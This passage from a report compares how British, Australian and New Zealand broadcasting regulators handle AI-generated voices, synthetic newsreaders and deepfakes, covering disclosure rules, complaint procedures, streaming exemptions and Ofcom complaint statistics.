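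Sections Seven and Eight of the Broadcasting Code cover fairness and privacy. They protect real people and organisations, so they would help a politician whose cloned voice was used to say things they never said. Only the person affected, or someone they have authorised, can complain to Ofcom under these sections. A listener who recognises a clone therefore cannot complain on the speaker's behalf without authorisation, and an invented presenter has no real person behind it who could be wronged. Antoniou adds that context and the public interest can justify exceptions to the code's rules.

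### The deepfake Queen

Ofcom had dealt with a prominent deepfake before it wrote the note. At 3.25pm on Christmas Day 2020, Channel 4 showed an "alternative Christmas message" in which an AI-generated Queen Elizabeth II joked about her family and the prime minister and danced on a table. In *Alternative Christmas Message 2020* (2020), published before the broadcast, the channel described the film as a warning about technology that spreads misinformation.

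Ofcom's *Weekly Broadcast Report* (2021) counted 347 complaints about Channel 4's deepfake Queen by 4 January. The total reached 354, according to both BBC News' *Channel 4 Deepfake Queen complaints dropped by Ofcom* and GoodTo's *Ofcom responds to hundreds of complaints over Channel 4's Queen 'deepfake' Christmas*. Although viewers knew the dancing Queen was a deepfake, this one programme drew more complaints than Ofcom found in two and a half years when it counted AI-related complaints more widely.

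Ofcom assessed the complaints and decided not to pursue them. A spokeswoman told BBC News that Channel 4 "made clear that the images were deliberately manipulated" to make viewers question what they see online. She added that audiences expected the satirical tone from this broadcaster.

The decision shows that disclosure can help a broadcaster under Ofcom's rules even though none of them requires it, because Ofcom considers disclosure as part of the context. The decision is a weaker test of whether the rules can deal with deception. The complaints were about decency and respect for the monarch, so Ofcom was mainly considering offence and did not need to decide whether the film had materially misled its audience. It would have had to decide that if a sober synthetic Queen had read a plausible address with no announcement before or after.

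Broadcasters also learn less from a decision like this than from a full investigation, because Ofcom normally publishes only the outcome. In January 2024 Ofcom received a freedom of information request about complaints it had not pursued over an unrelated Channel 4 comedy programme, and the requester objected that the record gave no reasons. Ofcom's reasons in the Queen's case are known because the press asked for a comment. They concern a disclosed satire, so they may be of limited use to a station planning an undisclosed AI newsreader.

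### Australia's rule on synthetic hosts

Commercial Radio & Audio, the industry body that drafts the Australian commercial radio code, gave AI its own section with two clauses. Under the first, if any regularly scheduled programme or news programme is "hosted by a synthetic voice generated by artificial intelligence", the licensee must "provide appropriate transparency of such fact".

A regularly scheduled programme is one broadcast at least once a month, so a one-off special is exempt unless it is news, which includes short bulletins and news flashes. The code does not define "hosted". The term is clear enough when one voice presents an entire programme, but a station could dispute whether the rule covers an AI sidekick that chats with a human presenter, or a voice that only names the next song. CADA would have struggled to deny that Thy was the host, because it called the programme *Workdays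 with Thy*.

The station can choose how to disclose:

- on air, in the same episode or a later one;
- on a website or social media channel of the programme, station or licensee, as appropriate;
- in any other way that the licensee considers appropriate in the circumstances.

Any one of these is enough, so a station never has to tell listeners on air. The code doesn't prescribe any wording or set a deadline for the "later episode". ACMA could still object that a notice at the bottom of an obscure web page is not "appropriate transparency". That objection would be harder to make under the third option, which refers to what the licensee considers appropriate.

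The second clause confines the duty to hosting. The code exempts other material in the same programme, such as weather, traffic, music and advertisements. It does not cover streaming. A human presenter can also read an AI-written bulletin without disclosure, because the rule concerns the voice. This is realistic, since ACMA reports that the network Southern Cross Austereo has used AI to collect local news from the internet, compile bulletins and write stories. A listener may reasonably care more about who selected and wrote the news than about who read it.

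The code's general defences also apply to disclosure. A failure to disclose is not a breach if it was trivial, a reasonable mistake, or the result of reasonable reliance on information from someone else. For example, a station would probably have a defence if the supplier of a syndicated show had assured it that the host was human.

Another difficulty is that a complaint must arrive within 30 days of the broadcast, but the station may disclose in a later episode. A station that receives a complaint could therefore add a notice to the next programme and argue that it had complied. ACMA might answer that transparency is not appropriate if the station provides it only after someone complains, but the text does not rule out the station's argument.

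The general rules apply alongside the new one. Stations must use reasonable efforts to present news accurately, and they must not simulate news or events in a way likely to mislead or alarm. The second rule would cover a fake eyewitness with an AI voice describing an imaginary bushfire, but it would not naturally cover a synthetic voice reading real news.

A station does not breach the accuracy rule if it makes an appropriate correction within 30 business days of receiving a complaint, or of learning that the complainant has gone to ACMA, whichever is later. A station could therefore reject a complaint about an AI newsreader's false statement and still avoid a breach by correcting the statement after the complainant goes to ACMA. It can make the correction on its website. However, a separate clause requires stations to correct significant errors in a timely manner once the errors are apparent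 or have been demonstrated, so a long delay would carry some risk.

### The industry's case and the voice actors' objection

Commercial Radio & Audio's *Code Review*, which opened the industry's review in 2025, described the existing code as "operating effectively". It proposed modernised wording and firmer duties to correct mistakes, but no AI rule. It invited comments on subjects including decency, misinformation, music and complaints, but not on synthetic voices. MEAA's *Radio Standards* (2025), a submission from the journalists' and performers' union, objected that generative AI in radio was unregulated.

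ACMA had instead suggested that stations might have to take special care to confirm unofficial sources, particularly material from social media, to avoid repeating misinformation. The final code has no such duty. Stations agreed to disclose when a host is synthetic, which requires only a line on a website, whereas checking doubtful material takes staff time on every story.

When ACMA registered the code in February 2026, the industry presented the AI provision as an achievement. *CRA welcomes registration of the new Commercial Radio Code of Practice*, from Commercial Radio & Audio (CRA), calls it the first mandatory AI transparency provision for on-air content in Australia. CRA's chief executive, Lizzie Young, said that the industry was being proactive about changing community standards. That description is generous, because the provision was missing from the opening proposals and appeared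 after the press had exposed Thy.

The regulator liked the rule partly because it leaves stations free to use the technology. In an ABC radio interview published by ACMA (2026), its chief AI officer, Samantha Yorke, said "we're not saying you can't do that". She hoped the other industries ACMA regulates would adopt the requirement. Lee (2026) drew the same distinction between transparency and restriction in *ACMA updates commercial radio code with AI disclosure, kids-hours and music debate*, and noted that the rule arrived shortly after newsroom cuts at Southern Cross Austereo that Mediaweek had linked partly to automation.

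The industry has since proposed an amendment to the code for January 2027, but it concerns gambling advertisements (Commercial Radio & Audio, *Regulation & Codes*).

Not all other Australian broadcasters have followed. The ABC added AI tools to its editorial standards in October 2025, and its AI principles include helping audiences understand how it uses the technology. Commercial television still operates under a code from 2015, according to ACMA's register. Yorke said the television industry had submitted an updated code in 2025, but ACMA had refused to register it because its safeguards were inadequate. A commercial television broadcaster that used a synthetic newsreader without disclosing it would therefore be subject only to general rules, much as in Britain.

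Voice actors thought the radio rule was far too narrow. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, told AAP that it was "not close to good enough", Dudley-Nicholson reported. He wanted people to have a legal right to know whenever they are not listening to a human.

His members have a financial interest in this, since a label might discourage a station from replacing them with AI, which the association estimates puts 5,000 local jobs at risk. But the gap he identified exists regardless. Advertising is a large part of a voice actor's work, and a listener might well want to know that the satisfied customer in an advertisement is synthetic.

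A disclosure rule also doesn't protect the person whose voice is copied. ACMA describes the case of Jordan Fritz, a voice actor in Western Australia who found that someone was using a clone of his voice without his consent. A radio station could make that clone its host and satisfy the new rule by saying on its website that the voice was AI-generated. Fritz would have to seek a remedy under other law, but in Britain he might be able to try a fairness complaint to Ofcom.

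### An accurate AI newsreader under both approaches

The two approaches differ most clearly when the only fault is concealment. Suppose a radio station's journalists write and check every item in its hourly news bulletin, and all of it is correct. An invented synthetic voice reads the bulletin, and the station tells nobody.

In Britain this would probably not break the Broadcasting Code. The news is accurate, the words offend nobody, and the voice belongs to no real person who could claim unfair treatment. A complainant could still argue under Rule 2.2 that the station had misled listeners about who was speaking, and could cite the Gaza decision. The station would reply that the narrator in Gaza was describing his own surroundings, while a newsreader passes on what others have written. Listeners who believed the bulletin were also correctly informed about the news. The station has the better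 argument, but it would be considerably weaker if the voice claimed to have visited the scene.

In Australia, the same bulletin would break the 2026 code if the station had not disclosed the voice anywhere. A complainant would not have to prove harm or show that the voice affected anyone's beliefs.

Whether the British result is a fault depends on what one thinks an audience is entitled to. If a code is meant to prevent harm, a true bulletin in an artificial voice needs no remedy, and a rule against it would punish a station for its choice of equipment. However, a human voice suggests that at least one person read the item aloud and could have noticed an absurd figure. A listener who knew that no one had done so might check an important story elsewhere. When ACMA announced the rule, its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, made the simpler argument that listeners want to know whether a voice is artificial.

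Small changes to the example alter the outcome. The table gives the likely results from the wording of the rules.

| Broadcast | Ofcom's Broadcasting Code | Australian commercial radio code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate bulletin, AI newsreader, no disclosure | Probably no breach | Breach of the AI rule |
| The same, with a notice on the station's website | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| AI newsreader gives a seriously false report | Probable breach of due accuracy | Possible breach, unless the station made reasonable efforts or corrects it in time |
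| Human reads an accurate bulletin that AI wrote, no disclosure | Probably no breach | No breach |
| AI voice reads an accurate traffic report within a human-hosted show | Probably no breach | Exempt |
| News item uses a politician's cloned voice for invented remarks, presented as real | Probable breach of accuracy, and grounds for a fairness complaint | Probable breach of the accuracy or simulated news rules; the AI rule does not apply |

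The Australian rule changes the result only in the first row. In the last row, where the potential harm is greatest, regulators in both countries would rely on rules that predate generative AI. A technology-neutral rule is also easier to apply to new uses, because a regulator can judge a false statement without first deciding whether an AI system counts as a host.

The advantage of the specific rule is certainty. A British station's lawyer would have to judge whether an undisclosed AI newsreader is materially misleading, while an Australian station's lawyer can easily tell whether disclosure is required. That should influence stations that intend to obey the rules, even if no listener ever complains. If a station prefers to keep quiet, the rule's effect depends on the chance of discovery. A suspicious listener would have to check the programme's website, the station's home page and several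 social media accounts before concluding that there was no notice, but ACMA could ask the station.

### How disclosure affects trust

Stations may have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI if audiences trust AI-assisted news less. In earlier experiments, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of detail in the notice affects trust.

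Forty people recruited around a research campus read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. In each of three sessions, each person read two articles about politics and two about lifestyle. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a single line at the top of each article, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated it. The other group saw a longer statement that described the tasks AI had performed, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

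After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, for a total score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see the article's source. At the end of a session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. The researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure in at least one session, which left 34.

| Disclosure | Trust in article (3–15) | Trust in outlet (3–15) | Articles whose source people checked | Would subscribe |
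|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 9.91 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 10.31 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 9.89 | 46% | 28% |

A one-line disclosure did not reduce trust scores. Detailed statements reduced them only for lifestyle articles, from an average of 9.94 without disclosure to 9.18. With detailed statements, subscriptions fell from 50% to 28% overall, which narrowly missed statistical significance, but the fall to 22% for articles that AI had largely written was significant. The rise in source-checking may not indicate distrust, because participants most often said they had checked a source out of interest in the topic.

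The study's design makes these results less certain than the table suggests. The session without disclosures always came first, so tiredness, practice or growing suspicion could explain part of any change. The comparison between short and detailed notices had about 17 people in each group, and most participants were aged 25 to 34. All of them read text, and none listened to a synthetic newsreader. A notice about the voice might matter less to an audience than one about the writing, or it might bother them more because they felt some attachment to the presenter.

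The six excluded people, 15% of participants, had missed or ignored the notice at least once, even though the researchers had placed it above the article and told everyone to read it. A much smaller share of radio listeners would probably see a notice on a web page that they have no reason to visit.

When shown both versions, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed statement and 11 the single line, even though the detailed statements seemed to lower their trust. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers* (Prajod, 2026), a position paper based on the same experiment, adds that 24 of the 34 wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. It also warns that readers may scroll past long notices while the outlet takes credit for openness.

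The experiment suggests that a station can announce its use of AI briefly and honestly without losing much. It doesn't show what the station would lose by hiding the AI and being found out, which also matters to the decision. CADA's audience figures would do little to deter a station from hiding it.

Several participants suggested a compromise in which a short notice leads to more detail for anyone who wants it. On radio, that could be one sentence at the start of a bulletin and a fuller explanation online. Australian stations are free to do this, but the code also lets them publish the online notice alone, and a station that fears an on-air notice would reduce its listeners' trust has a strong incentive to choose that option.

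## Which services the rules reach

Australia's disclosure rule applies to a synthetic host on licensed radio, but not to the same host on the station's stream. Such differences are common because broadcasting law usually attaches duties to a licence or a means of delivery. In Britain and Australia, a commercial radio station must follow the content code because it holds a licence. New Zealand's Broadcasting Act applies to anyone who "broadcasts", so the BSA's reach depends on how the Act defines broadcasting.

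### One bulletin by five routes

Suppose a commercial radio station uses a synthetic voice to read the news without telling anyone, and the bulletin gets an important fact wrong. People might hear the bulletin on the radio, the station's live stream, its catch-up service, a video platform such as YouTube, or a foreign website that has copied it.

| Route | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
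| Licensed radio | Broadcasting Code; complain to the station or Ofcom | Commercial radio code, including the AI rule; complain to the station, then ACMA |
| Station's live stream | No separate radio licence; complain to Ofcom about the identical licensed broadcast | Outside the code and the AI rule; complain to the station informally |
| Catch-up service | No content code for audio; television-like video has its own rules, and complaints go to the provider, then Ofcom | Outside the code and the AI rule; complain to the station informally |
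| Video platform | The platform's own rules; complain to the platform | The platform's own rules; complain to the platform, or to the eSafety Commissioner about certain serious harms, which do not include inaccurate news |
| Foreign website | No British broadcasting code; complain to the publisher or a body in its own country | No Australian broadcasting code; complain to the publisher or a body in its own country |

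A British listener who hears the bulletin online has some indirect protection. An internet-only radio station does not need an Ofcom licence. But if the same bulletin also aired on licensed radio, someone who heard the stream or the catch-up version can complain about that broadcast, because Ofcom accepts complaints from anyone. They cannot do this if the station made the bulletin only for its app. A scheduled television channel, by contrast, can need a British licence even if it reaches viewers only over the internet.

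An Australian listener is in a weaker position because a valid complaint must concern something the complainant heard the station broadcast. Someone who heard only the stream would struggle to meet that condition, but someone who heard the programme on the radio could complain about both the error and the undisclosed AI voice.

On a video platform, the station is one of millions of uploaders. Ofcom supervises large platforms' safety systems but does not rule on complaints about individual videos. If a foreign site copies the bulletin, the original station is still responsible for its own broadcast, but the site holds no licence that either regulator could use as leverage.

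### Australia's streaming exemption

The Australian gap predates AI radio, since ministers have excluded programmes delivered over the internet from the legal definition of a broadcasting service since 2000. In a 2013 copyright case, the Full Federal Court held that a radio programme sent over the internet belonged to a different service from the same programme sent by a transmitter. The 2026 code keeps that division, and Dudley-Nicholson listed streaming among the exemptions from the AI rule.

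When ACMA announced the rule, its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, asked stations to extend the code's safeguards voluntarily to their "on-demand streaming services". She gave no deadline, but expected that "new regulations may need to be put in place" if they did not.

The exemption for streaming makes little practical difference when a station broadcasts and streams a programme at the same time. The station must disclose its synthetic host to the radio audience, and online listeners could see a notice on its website just as easily. The exemption matters more for programmes that exist only online. If ARN closed CADA's digital radio service but kept its stream, Thy could continue as host under the code with no notice anywhere.

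### The Platform's broadcast and the first complaint

New Zealand's BSA tried to close a similar gap by interpreting its existing broadcasting statute to cover an online service. The case did not involve AI, but it is the fullest recent test of whether a complaints body can extend an old statute in this way.

The Platform is an online media company that streams talk programmes for nine hours a day and earns money from advertising and subscriptions. On 22 July 2025 its founder, Sean Plunket, used his morning show to attack a proposal to give Māori culture a larger role in the work of the national fire service. He called tikanga, or Māori customs and values, "mumbo jumbo". A listener, whom the BSA calls WK, complained to The Platform about comments he considered racist. His complaint included some arguments developed with generative AI. The Platform called him a "plonker" and replied that it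 was not subject to the BSA, so he complained to the BSA.

The BSA reviewed its powers over online content in 2019 and announced in 2020 that it would consider a complaint about an online broadcast if no other standards body covered the provider and the complaint raised a matter of public interest or a risk of harm. WK's complaint was the first to meet these conditions. The BSA sent both sides a draft ruling in October 2025 and accepted jurisdiction on 31 March 2026.

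### The argument over "broadcasting"

The Act defines broadcasting as the transmission of programmes to the public "by radio waves or other means of telecommunication". It excludes a transmission made on one person's demand and meant only for that person. In *WK and The Platform Media NZ Ltd* (2026), the Broadcasting Standards Authority therefore had to decide whether the internet is a means of telecommunication and whether a live stream is a transmission on demand.

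The BSA found the first question fairly easy. The ordinary meaning of "telecommunication" includes the internet, and Parliament could have limited the Act to the radio spectrum, as it had in the 1976 law. The Act also has a narrower definition of "broadcaster" for its election rules, covering only radio and television, which Parliament would not have needed if the main definition were equally narrow. A royal commission had recommended in 1986 that broadcasting law cover cable, so people were already considering regulation beyond the airwaves when Parliament wrote the Act. New Zealand law also requires courts and tribunals to apply statutes to new circumstances as they arise.

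The exception for transmissions on demand was harder to apply. The BSA did not think that a person who clicks the link to The Platform's live stream has "demanded" the content, because all live listeners receive the same programme and, though they may know the host's style, they do not know what he is about to discuss. It accepted that there was a technical argument for treating every stream as on demand, since a stream starts only when a user's device requests it from a server. It thought that services such as Netflix would generally fall within the exception, because each viewer chooses a film and when to start it, but left that question for a future case.

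On this reading, a bulletin that software generates on request for one listener would fit the exception better than a film does, because nobody else receives it.

The Platform answered that radio is one-way, whereas internet users choose what they receive. Reality Check Radio, another online outlet, joined the case and argued that the Act was meant to govern users of scarce spectrum. It noted that official reviews since the early 2010s had described online content as a regulatory gap. Both said only Parliament could fill such a gap. The Platform also warned that the BSA's reading would cover individuals who posted videos on social media.

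The BSA answered the warning by confining its ruling to a New Zealand company that streams continuously to the public, presents itself as a media outlet and earns revenue from it. It said the Act was not directed at individuals who share content occasionally, because the Act requires broadcasters to file annual returns and pay levies. This is a sensible limit, but the definition of broadcasting contains nothing about companies or revenue. Someone who livestreams alone every morning and sells advertising would still have reason to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

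Lawyers and commentators disagreed about the ruling. In *Attempt to de-Platform the BSA fails*, the media lawyer Steven Price (2026) thought the ruling was correct and an orthodox reading of the statute, though he saw quite good arguments on both sides. He later added that he understood Reality Check Radio to offer only downloads, in which case the ruling would not apply to it. Two similar talk outlets could then have different duties because only one streams live.

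In *Broadcasting Standards Authority's Jurisdiction Grab*, the Substack writer djhdcj called the BSA's analysis of free speech rights perfunctory. The BSA had charged online outlets no levies and written no code for them, which djhdcj found hard to reconcile with a claim that its jurisdiction had always been clear. Djhdcj argued that the BSA should have asked the High Court for a declaration.

The High Court has apparently not decided the point. In early November 2026, the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *High Court appeals* listed no judgment about The Platform. Either party can appeal within a month of a BSA decision, and the list covers only judgments, so an appeal could have been pending.

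### The complaints upheld in August 2026

The dispute had meanwhile led to a second complaint. On 15 October 2025, the day after the BSA sent its confidential draft, Plunket read the correspondence on air. He gave WK's full name at least 10 times and described him as a left-wing activist who ran a charity linked to a lobby group. WK said he ran no charities and had never heard of the group. Later that day The Platform published WK's name and email address online. WK received a threatening email almost immediately, followed by many abusive messages.

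The BSA upheld both complaints on 11 August 2026 in a second decision, also titled *WK and The Platform Media NZ Ltd* (2026). It found that the July programme breached the standard of good taste and decency because it kept up scornful, one-sided comments about Māori for much of the morning. The "mumbo jumbo" remark alone would not have breached the standard. The BSA also found that the October programme seriously breached privacy and breached the duty to maintain standards consistent with law and order. The Platform sent no submissions on the substance of either complaint.

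No code existed for online broadcasters, so the BSA applied the general duties in section 4 of the Act and used its existing code as a guide. Price (2026) argued in *De-Platformed* that this led it to the wrong result. WK had complained about racism, which the existing code covers under its discrimination and denigration standard. That standard has a high threshold, which the programme might not have met. The BSA instead used a decency standard that it has almost always applied to swearing, sex and nudity, and Price thought it had stretched that standard to punish political opinions.

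Price describes the Act as directly imposing duties on decency, privacy, law and order, and balance, while leaving matters such as accuracy to the codes. Without a code for online stations, the BSA might have jurisdiction over a station whose AI newsreader broadcast a false story, but no accuracy standard that clearly applied to it.

The BSA made no orders against The Platform. It cited the novelty of the case, the time that had passed and the uncertain future of the regulatory system, and acknowledged that system's "limits and obsolescence". WK had waited just over a year for a ruling on his first complaint and had received threats in the meantime. His experience may deter others from complaining about a presenter with loyal followers.

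### The plan to abolish the BSA

Politicians had already objected to the draft ruling. Winston Peters, leader of the coalition party New Zealand First, accused the BSA of "Soviet-era Stasi" behaviour, and ACT, another coalition party, proposed a bill to abolish it. On 6 May 2026, five weeks after the BSA confirmed its jurisdiction, the government announced that it would abolish the BSA. In the National Party's *Government to disestablish the BSA* (2026), the media minister, Paul Goldsmith, said that audiences now move between broadcasts, podcasts and online platforms, but that the BSA oversees only a small part of what they see and hear.

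Goldsmith wants the New Zealand Media Council, through which the press regulates itself, to become the main regulator of journalism. This would remove the distinction between broadcast and streamed news, but Te Waha Nui's *Goldsmith says media council will cope with BSA axing* (2026) points out that membership is voluntary. A company running an undisclosed AI news channel could decline to join.

Alice Neville (2026), in *Government officials think scrapping the BSA is a really bad idea*, describes another proposal to treat all platforms alike, which the culture ministry put out for consultation early in 2025. It would have brought professional media under one set of rules, however they were delivered. Industry bodies would have handled complaints, with a public regulator as a backstop. Officials later warned the minister of "significant potential risks to audiences" if he abolished the BSA.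 They also said the government's haste had left them little evidence about the likely effects.

Te Waha Nui's *Media academics urge government to reconsider scrapping of BSA* (2026) reports that more than 60 media academics asked the government to modernise the BSA instead of abolishing it. The Free Speech Union's *Government Scraps BSA* welcomed the abolition, arguing that Parliament had declined for more than 20 years to give the BSA power over the internet. The union had gathered over 12,000 signatures on a petition against the BSA's claim to that power, and it wanted the open cases dropped at once. Price replied that a minister cannot order that, because the BSA must apply the existing law until Parliament changes it.

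The government introduced its bill just before Parliament dissolved for the 2026 election, too late for a first reading. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that the coalition would need the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in power. The bill's future is therefore uncertain.

The Broadcasting Standards Authority continues to operate in the meantime, but it has stopped work on its wider review of online broadcasting. It says in its *Jurisdiction FAQs* that it expects to consider further complaints about online broadcasts only if they raise major issues of public interest or potential harm. A complaint about a synthetic voice reading accurate news on an online station would probably not meet that test.

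### On-demand services in Britain and Ireland

Britain chose to legislate rather than reinterpret existing law. That law already covered video-on-demand services with television-like programmes, but imposed far fewer rules on them than on broadcasters. The on-demand rules restrict incitement to hatred and material that could seriously harm children, for example, but do not require news to be accurate or impartial. They also apply only to services within UK jurisdiction, which left out Netflix because it serves British viewers from the Netherlands.

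The Media Act 2024 creates a category of larger "Tier 1" services, which can include foreign ones, and requires Ofcom to write a standards code for them. The Act's objectives for that code largely follow those for broadcasting, including due accuracy and due impartiality in news. Once the code applied, a viewer would have grounds to complain to Ofcom if an AI newsreader in a programme on a Tier 1 service gave a seriously false report. The Act does not require the service to disclose that the newsreader is synthetic.

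Ofcom published a draft code in 2026 and took comments until 7 August. The law firm RPC's *Take 10* (2026) explains how the draft adapts the rules to on-demand viewing. Broadcasters protect children partly by showing unsuitable programmes after 9pm, but this does not work when viewers choose when to watch. Providers would instead have to use measures such as age ratings, content warnings, parental controls and age checks.

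The new code will not cover the radio bulletin, because a catch-up service that offers only audio is not an on-demand programme service under British law, however large its audience. A short news clip on a social media account will usually be outside the Tier 1 rules too.

Ireland's experience suggests that people may make little use of a new right to complain. The Irish public gained the right to complain about video-on-demand services in 2023. RadioToday's *Radio complaints keep Irish regulators busy* (2026) reports that, of the complaints made to the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, since March 2023, 56% were about radio, just over 41% about television, and only 2.6% about video on demand.

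Part of the difference probably comes from what these services show. More than three quarters of the complaints concerned news and current affairs, while services such as Apple TV+ mostly offer drama and other entertainment. People who choose a programme from a menu, with its age rating beside it, are also less likely to come across something that offends them. But some viewers may not know about their right to complain, and Aoife MacEvilly, the commissioner responsible, said it was "really important for people to know" that they could use it. The percentages do not show how much each explanation contributes, so Ofcom has reason not to treat a low number of complaints in the first year of its Tier 1 code as proof that viewers are content.

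### Fake newsreaders on online platforms

People who fake news broadcasts to deceive viewers usually put them on online platforms, where they need no licence. In January 2024, about six months before a British general election, the communications company Fenimore Harper reported finding 143 Facebook advertisements from the previous month that contained deepfakes of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The advertisements might have reached 400,000 people. In one, a fake version of the BBC newsreader Sarah Campbell announced a scandal about Sunak's finances as breaking news. The story led viewers towards a fraudulent investment scheme.

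A complaint under the Broadcasting Code would have failed however many people recognised the fake, because no broadcaster had aired the advertisement. The BBC's complaints process could not have helped either, because the BBC had not made the film. Meta, which owns Facebook, could remove the advertisements, and said it had disabled most of them before the report came out. It is not clear how long each one stayed up, but the campaign lasted about a month. That is shorter than many broadcasting investigations, but still a long time for a false news report to circulate near an election.

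Other fakes use an invented broadcaster. In *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), the research company Graphika described videos from one called Wolf News, which it had first seen in late 2022. Two AI-generated newsreaders presented stories that favoured the Chinese government. Graphika linked the videos to a known pro-Chinese influence campaign and traced the newsreaders to stock characters sold by the London company Synthesia, which said that the users had broken its terms. Researchers who were already tracking the campaign found the videos. None got more than 300 views, so waiting for viewers to complain would have been a poor way to find them.

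A bill before the UK Parliament, introduced by 9 September 2026, would apply the licensing model to social media platforms. They would need an Ofcom licence to keep operating in the British market and could lose it for breaking the conditions, according to the CADE Project's *Social Media Platforms (Ofcom Licensing) Bill presented in UK Parliament* (2026). A licence would give Ofcom more leverage over a company such as Meta, but the anonymous advertiser behind a fake newsreader would still be unlicensed.

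## How many complaints arrive and how few become investigations

Even when a regulator has jurisdiction, it closes nearly all complaints at the first assessment. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom referred one case in 305 for investigation.

### Ofcom's totals

The figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Ofcom's *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts*.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
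|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 72,442 | 65,968 |
| Cases assessed | 9,408 | 8,544 |
| Cases referred for investigation | 36 | 28 |
| Investigations completed | 57 | 25 |
| – breach | 33 | 14 |
| – resolved | 4 | 6 |
| – no breach | 4 | 1 |
| – discontinued | 16 | 4 |

"Resolved" usually means the broadcaster had already taken suitable steps to fix a breach, so Ofcom kept the matter on file without recording a breach.

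Ofcom's cases averaged 7.7 complaints each in both 2024/25 and 2025/26. It referred 0.38% of cases for investigation in the first year and 0.33% in the second. It found a breach in 58% of the investigations it completed in the first year and 56% in the second.

The 65,968 complaints and the 14 breaches relate to different sets of programmes, so the ratio between them, about 4,700 to 1, does not measure how many complaints it takes to produce a breach. Ofcom had launched 10 of the 25 investigations it finished in 2025/26 before the year began, as it had 31 of the 57 it finished the year before. Some cases from 2025/26 will also count in a later year's results. Ofcom referred 28 cases in 2025/26 but started and finished only 15 investigations, so up to 13 may still have been open at the end of March.

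The referral rate avoids most of this problem because both of its numbers come from the same year's cases. A true success rate would follow each year's cases to the end, but Ofcom's totals don't separate the outcomes of old and new investigations. In 2024/25, for example, Ofcom referred 36 cases and completed 26 new investigations, leaving 10. It finished 10 older investigations the following year, which may be the same ones, but the totals don't show how many of the 36 ended in a breach.

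Completed investigations fell by more than half between 2024/25 and 2025/26, although complaints fell by only 9%. Much of the drop was in due impartiality cases, which fell from 21 completed investigations to one. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two impartiality decisions against GB News. Ofcom then withdrew three related decisions and discontinued six other investigations. The number of investigations can therefore change greatly for reasons unrelated to the number of complaints.

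### Which complaints succeed

Ofcom also divides the 2025/26 figures by subject. One complaint can appear in more than one row.

| Subject | Cases | Complaints | Breaches | Investigations | Cases per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 1,232 | 2,113 | 6 | 9 | 137 |
| Protection of children | 680 | 2,939 | 2 | 3 | 227 |
| Harm | 4,471 | 46,408 | 5 | 7 | 639 |
| Offence | 4,558 | 48,924 | 2 | 6 | 760 |
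| Due impartiality | 1,491 | 5,285 | 1 | 1 | 1,491 |

The first row includes charity appeals, commercial references and the number of minutes of advertising. It had the fewest complaints but the most investigations, with one for every 137 cases compared with one for every 760 in the offence row. These ratios mix years in the same way as the totals, but the difference is large. A plausible explanation is that exceeding the advertising limit is a question of fact, while judging whether a joke went too far depends on context and freedom of expression.

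A disclosure rule for AI voices is closer to the advertising rule. If a station never disclosed its synthetic host, staff can establish that quickly. Complaints about non-disclosure may be rare, but they should be much easier to decide than complaints about offence.

People whose voice or image has been misused can complain through a separate fairness and privacy procedure. Ofcom considered 218 fairness and privacy complaints in 2025/26 but concluded only four adjudications. It rejected three of those complaints, and the fourth was withdrawn or discontinued.

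### ACMA's smaller numbers

Between April and June 2026, ACMA completed 33 assessments, which led to four investigations. It also finished one investigation and found that a Channel Seven news programme in Adelaide had broken rules on distressing material and privacy. In the previous quarter, ACMA made 19 assessments, which also led to four investigations. Over the half-year, it investigated 8 of the 52 matters it assessed, or 15%.

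That is nearly 50 times Ofcom's rate, but the gap doesn't measure willingness to investigate, because Australians must normally take a code complaint to the broadcaster first and most complaints go no further. The ABC alone received 8,686 complaints about its content in the year to June 2026, while ACMA made 52 assessments in six months for all broadcasters. Ofcom receives most complaints directly, including the trivial and mistaken ones that an Australian broadcaster would have answered itself.

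The BBC First rule has a similar effect in Britain. Ofcom assessed 1,648 complaints about BBC programmes in 2025/26 and sent 1,486 back because the complainant had not completed the BBC's complaints process.

### A few programmes draw most of the complaints

In 2025, Ofcom received almost 50,000 complaints about more than 8,000 programmes. About three in ten concerned *Love Island*, a dating show on ITV2. Four episodes on consecutive days in July drew 9,354 complaints in total, mostly about the alleged bullying of one contestant. The ten most complained-about broadcasts accounted for about a third of the year's complaints, and the remaining programmes averaged about four each.

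Complaints were even more concentrated in 2024. The ten most complained-about programmes drew 61% of that year's complaints about television, according to the website RXTV, and two of them drew almost half of all complaints. One of the two, a TalkTV interview, attracted 17,366 complaints, according to Ofcom's *TV’s most complained about programmes of 2024 officially revealed* (2024). In 2021, complaints rose 124% on the year before to more than 150,000, and Ofcom's *I don’t believe it!* (2021) attributed most of them to a relatively small number of shows.

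The number of complaints Ofcom receives in a year depends heavily on whether there are a few big controversies. Between 2020/21 and 2025/26 the annual total ranged from 36,908 to 142,660, nearly a fourfold difference. The number of cases varied much less, from 8,544 to 11,932. Cases are a better measure of Ofcom's workload and of how many different programmes drew complaints.

Grouping complaints into cases also helps the lone complainant. Fewer than two complaints a week mention AI, and one about a synthetic newsreader might well be the only complaint about its programme. Ofcom would still treat it as a case and assess it against the code, as it would the *Love Island* episode that drew 3,547 complaints.

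Ofcom warns in its weekly reports that the number of complaints does not indicate how serious an issue is. The most complained-about single broadcast in its history, with 54,595 complaints, is a 2021 edition of *Good Morning Britain* in which Piers Morgan said he did not believe Meghan Markle's account of her mental health. Ofcom found no breach, whereas its finding against the BBC's Gaza documentary followed only 20 complaints.

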